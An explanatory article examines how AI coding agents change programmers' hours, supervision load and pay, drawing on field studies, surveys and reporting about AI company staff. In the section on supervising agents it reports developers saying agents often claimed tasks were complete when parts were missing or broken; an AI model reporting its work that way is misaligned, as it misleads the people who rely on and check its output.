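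AI became more prominent during the 2026 campaign, mainly through disputes over data centres. Cameron describes these disputes as a proxy for wider worries about affordability, alongside concerns about electricity and water. Voters who rejected a data centre may have been thinking about their electricity bills, so their votes are a poor measure of how many expect AI to take their jobs.

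## What AI agents do to working hours and pay

Even if agents put few people out of work, they may change how long people work and what they earn. Andreessen told Rogan that programmers with agents are working more hours than ever, and that they look terrible but are "absolutely ecstatic". He presented this as good news, assuming they work long hours because they want to. That may be true of someone building her own company, but an employee may work late because her manager now expects twice as much from her.

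### Why an hour of sleep costs more

Suppose a programmer produces $100 worth of software in an hour alone and $400 worth with agents. Going to bed an hour early used to cost her $100 of output, and now it costs $400. Agents that stop and wait for her answer add to the temptation to stay up. If an agent stops 45 minutes after she falls asleep, it sits idle for the rest of an eight-hour night. Twenty such agents would sit idle for a total of 145 hours.

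But higher output per hour is also a reason to work less. The same programmer could produce in two hours what used to take her eight, then go home. Her choice depends on how much she values more software or money over free time. The 145 hours are a loss only if she had useful work for the agents, because an idle agent uses no tokens.

Tired people are also worse supervisors. Suppose ten of the day's reports contain a serious error, and she catches nine when rested but only seven when exhausted. Staying up then triples the number she misses, from one to three.

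Andreessen praised bots for not needing rest, but the people who run them go without it. If a person has to check the work, a bot that runs nonstop gives that person more to check. An exhausted employee might reasonably complain to HR about her hours, though the joke treated such complaints as a nuisance.

### Where the "AI vampire" comes from

The phrase seems to come from "The AI Vampire", an essay that the programmer Steve Yegge published in February 2026. He meant it as a warning. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Yegge imagines a programmer who is the only person at a company using AI and who works eight hours a day at ten times the normal productivity. The employer keeps all the extra value, the colleagues are resentful, and the programmer ends up exhausted, or "drained by a company", as Yegge puts it.

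In that passage the company drains the programmer, whereas Andreessen repeated a version in which the programmer is the vampire only because he is awake at night.

Yegge attributes the exhaustion to agents doing the easy work and leaving people with the difficult decisions. He can comfortably make those decisions for only a few hours at a time, and he thinks four hours of agent work a day is a realistic pace. He also says he needs more sleep than before.

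### The Berkeley field study

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley's business school, saw work expand in this way at an American technology company with 200 employees. They reported early results in *Harvard Business Review* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*). Between April and December 2025, Ye regularly watched people work and sat in on their meetings, and did more than 40 interviews.

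In an interview with the university's Laura Counts, Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that a colleague used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what had been breaks. They also kept several jobs going at once, sometimes with multiple agents. Often nobody had asked them to do this. Ye warned that managers can come to treat the extra effort as normal and then expect still more.

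She was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked about their work. They spoke of momentum and new abilities when describing prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on the job as a whole. Andreessen's programmers could therefore be ecstatic while working at two in the morning and still look back on the month with regret. Ye and Ranganathan studied a single company without a comparison group, so their work shows how work with AI can spread into people's free time but not how many hours it adds.

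### What the data show about hours

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used diaries of how Americans spent their days between 2004 and 2023. People in occupations with more AI exposure worked longer and had less leisure. Emory Business (2025) put the difference at 3.5 hours a week for someone who moves into a highly exposed job, or almost 9% of a 40-hour week. Jiang and colleagues found that the lost leisure was time with other people, not screen time. However, the diaries end before coding agents became common, and exposure describes an occupation's tasks, not whether a particular person used AI.

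ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer activity, has more recent figures. Its *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) covered 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. From start to end, the working day averaged 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for those who did. But as Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) pointed out, people who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI.

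The company's earlier data make that explanation more plausible. In March, ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) found that the average workday among 163,638 employees had become 2% shorter while AI use surged. If a fifth of them had started using AI and each had added 48 minutes, the smallest gap in the October figures, the average day would have grown by about ten minutes unless something else shortened it. The same research also found signs of strain. Fortune (2026) reported that uninterrupted work sessions had become 9% shorter and that AI did not save its users time on any activity. Productive hours on Saturdays rose by 46%, although ActivTrak also classed more employees as having healthy work patterns than in the previous two years.

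The most detailed figures for programmers come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output by the number of code changes and reached its target in the tenth month.

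| Average per developer | January to April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Days active a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days active a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Share of activity far outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Time from first to last activity in a day | 4.7 hours | 5.6 hours |

Developers worked somewhat longer, but far less than twice as long. Extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The recorded increase in hours may also be too high, because each additional change leaves a time stamp that can make the workday look longer. A typical developer at this company worked one more day a month and a few more late evenings, a much smaller change than giving up sleep.

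### How tiring it is to supervise agents

Most programmers who use agents say they make their work easier. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 72% said tasks took less mental effort, and 72% said coding was more enjoyable. They still found supervising agents demanding, because they had to understand and check work they had not produced. About two in five said agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

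Other surveys are less favourable but don't show general exhaustion. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical staff who used agents reported a lower mental load and 31% a higher one. Among frequent AI users in all kinds of jobs, most told Gallup that their mental effort had not changed (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

These averages may not describe Andreessen's programmers, because few people work as they do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that just over 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Somebody running 20 agents is well outside the normal range, and Yegge's account of heavy use may be a better guide to how that feels than a survey of people running one or two.

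AI also creates work that users can overlook when they estimate how much time it saves them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* found that 55% of respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites AI Work Institute research on people who save up to 11 hours a week. They spend about 6.5 of those hours setting up AI tools, maintaining their workflows and fixing mistakes, which leaves a net saving of about 4.5 hours.

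### Long weeks at the AI companies

In August 2026, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google described longer working weeks to the BBC, although employees at AI companies should be among the first to notice if agents shortened the week on their own. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarized their accounts. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic said big development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, or almost 13 hours a day without a day off. A former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks. Meta staff said they had been "drafted" into AI teams, and one said that people who refused had to quit.

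Competition between the companies explains much of this. Technology firms demanded long hours ahead of product launches well before agents existed, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues. The accounts are therefore weak evidence that agents lengthen the working week, but they show that good access to agents doesn't shorten it when an employer wants more output. OpenAI itself encouraged other companies this year to try a four-day week without cutting pay. Meta's technology chief said staff should use the time AI saves to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb", according to a headline on the same site.

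### Founders, hobbyists and employees

The long hours are easier to justify for people who own what they make. If a late night of work adds $100,000 to a start-up's value, a founder with 30% of the shares gains $30,000, while an employee with 0.1% gains $100. A hobbyist may earn nothing but can stop whenever the project gets dull. InternetUA notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spoken publicly about his own 90-hour weeks, but he co-founded the company.

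Andreessen's examples come mostly from people with this kind of freedom. Torvalds used an agent on a hobby project, and Carmack runs his own AI company. The programmers with 20 agents are what Andreessen calls the "state of the art" in Silicon Valley, where a venture capitalist spends much of his time with founders. His description may be accurate for them, but it is weak evidence about someone who maintains an insurer's claims system and whose manager counts her code changes.

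Employees outside that circle report more pressure. In October, EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) covered a poll of 1,068 Americans with computer-based jobs, commissioned by the time-tracking company Hubstaff. Of those who used AI, 46% said they had to handle more work since they started using it, and 26% said they spent the time they saved on extra tasks. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* that most ordinary workers had not had the shorter day their bosses described. Managers usually have more say over when they stop work, which may explain the difference.

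Workers also seem to be growing more negative about AI. Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, reported this trend in about September. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) took it as a sign that AI is mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing them. Merchant is a prominent critic of the industry, and people with a grievance may be more likely to post a review. Still, both this finding and the surveys of contented developers can be true, because many developers chose their agents, whereas some of the anger Merchant describes is directed at bosses who push AI on their staff.

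### Who gets paid for the extra output

Andreessen expects people who direct agents to earn more. The most sought-after AI programmers may earn $50 million a year. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so $50 million would pay roughly 375 developers at that rate. If one developer in a group of 1,000 moved from the median to $50 million, the group's average pay would rise to about $183,000, even though the other 999 earned the same as before.

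Companies also pay these sums mainly to people who can build the models, a skill very few have, whereas many more people can learn to use an agent. At the company with the doubled target, He and colleagues found no significant difference in the gains of junior, senior and more highly ranked engineers. An employer has little reason to pay a premium for something most of its developers can do. The gains grew with months of use, though, so an experienced user may have some bargaining power until colleagues catch up.

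Research on the wider workforce suggests that employees keep little of the gains from AI. Jiang and colleagues found that the gains often went to firms or their customers, especially where workers had limited bargaining power. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a similar result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. Someone on $100,000 whose time savings are worth $3,000 would therefore receive between $90 and $210 more a year. Both studies cover the period before today's agents, which could raise productivity enough for employers to compete harder for staff.

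Longer hours can also reduce hourly pay for workers on a fixed salary. American law exempts most well-paid programmers from overtime pay. A developer on $133,000 who goes from 40 hours a week to 43.5 earns about 8% less per hour, and would need a rise of almost 9% to restore her hourly rate.

Some of the money goes to the companies that sell the agents. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $42 a month per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 by the following April, a rate of more than $10,000 a year. That may be a good purchase for a firm that gets twice as many code changes, but the firm can't spend that money on salaries.

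### Whether the long nights will last

Supporters of agents can reply that much of this is a phase. People stay up late with any exciting new tool, and they will be able to stop earlier when agents need less help. Some evidence supports both points. At the company with the doubled target, extra working days explained about a third of the jump in output when a developer first adopted AI, but almost none of the later growth, which came from developers producing more per day.

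Agents are also taking on longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Nobody has to wake up to help an agent that can work through the night without asking a question.

Machines can also take over some of the checking. As output grew at the company with the doubled target, the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is encouraging, but that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

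However, less supervision per agent shortens the working day only if people don't add more agents. If each report takes half as long to check but a programmer runs twice as many agents, she spends just as long checking. A founder can decide that ten agents are enough, but an employee can do so only if her manager doesn't raise her target. If the manager does raise it, the excitement may wear off long before the target comes down.
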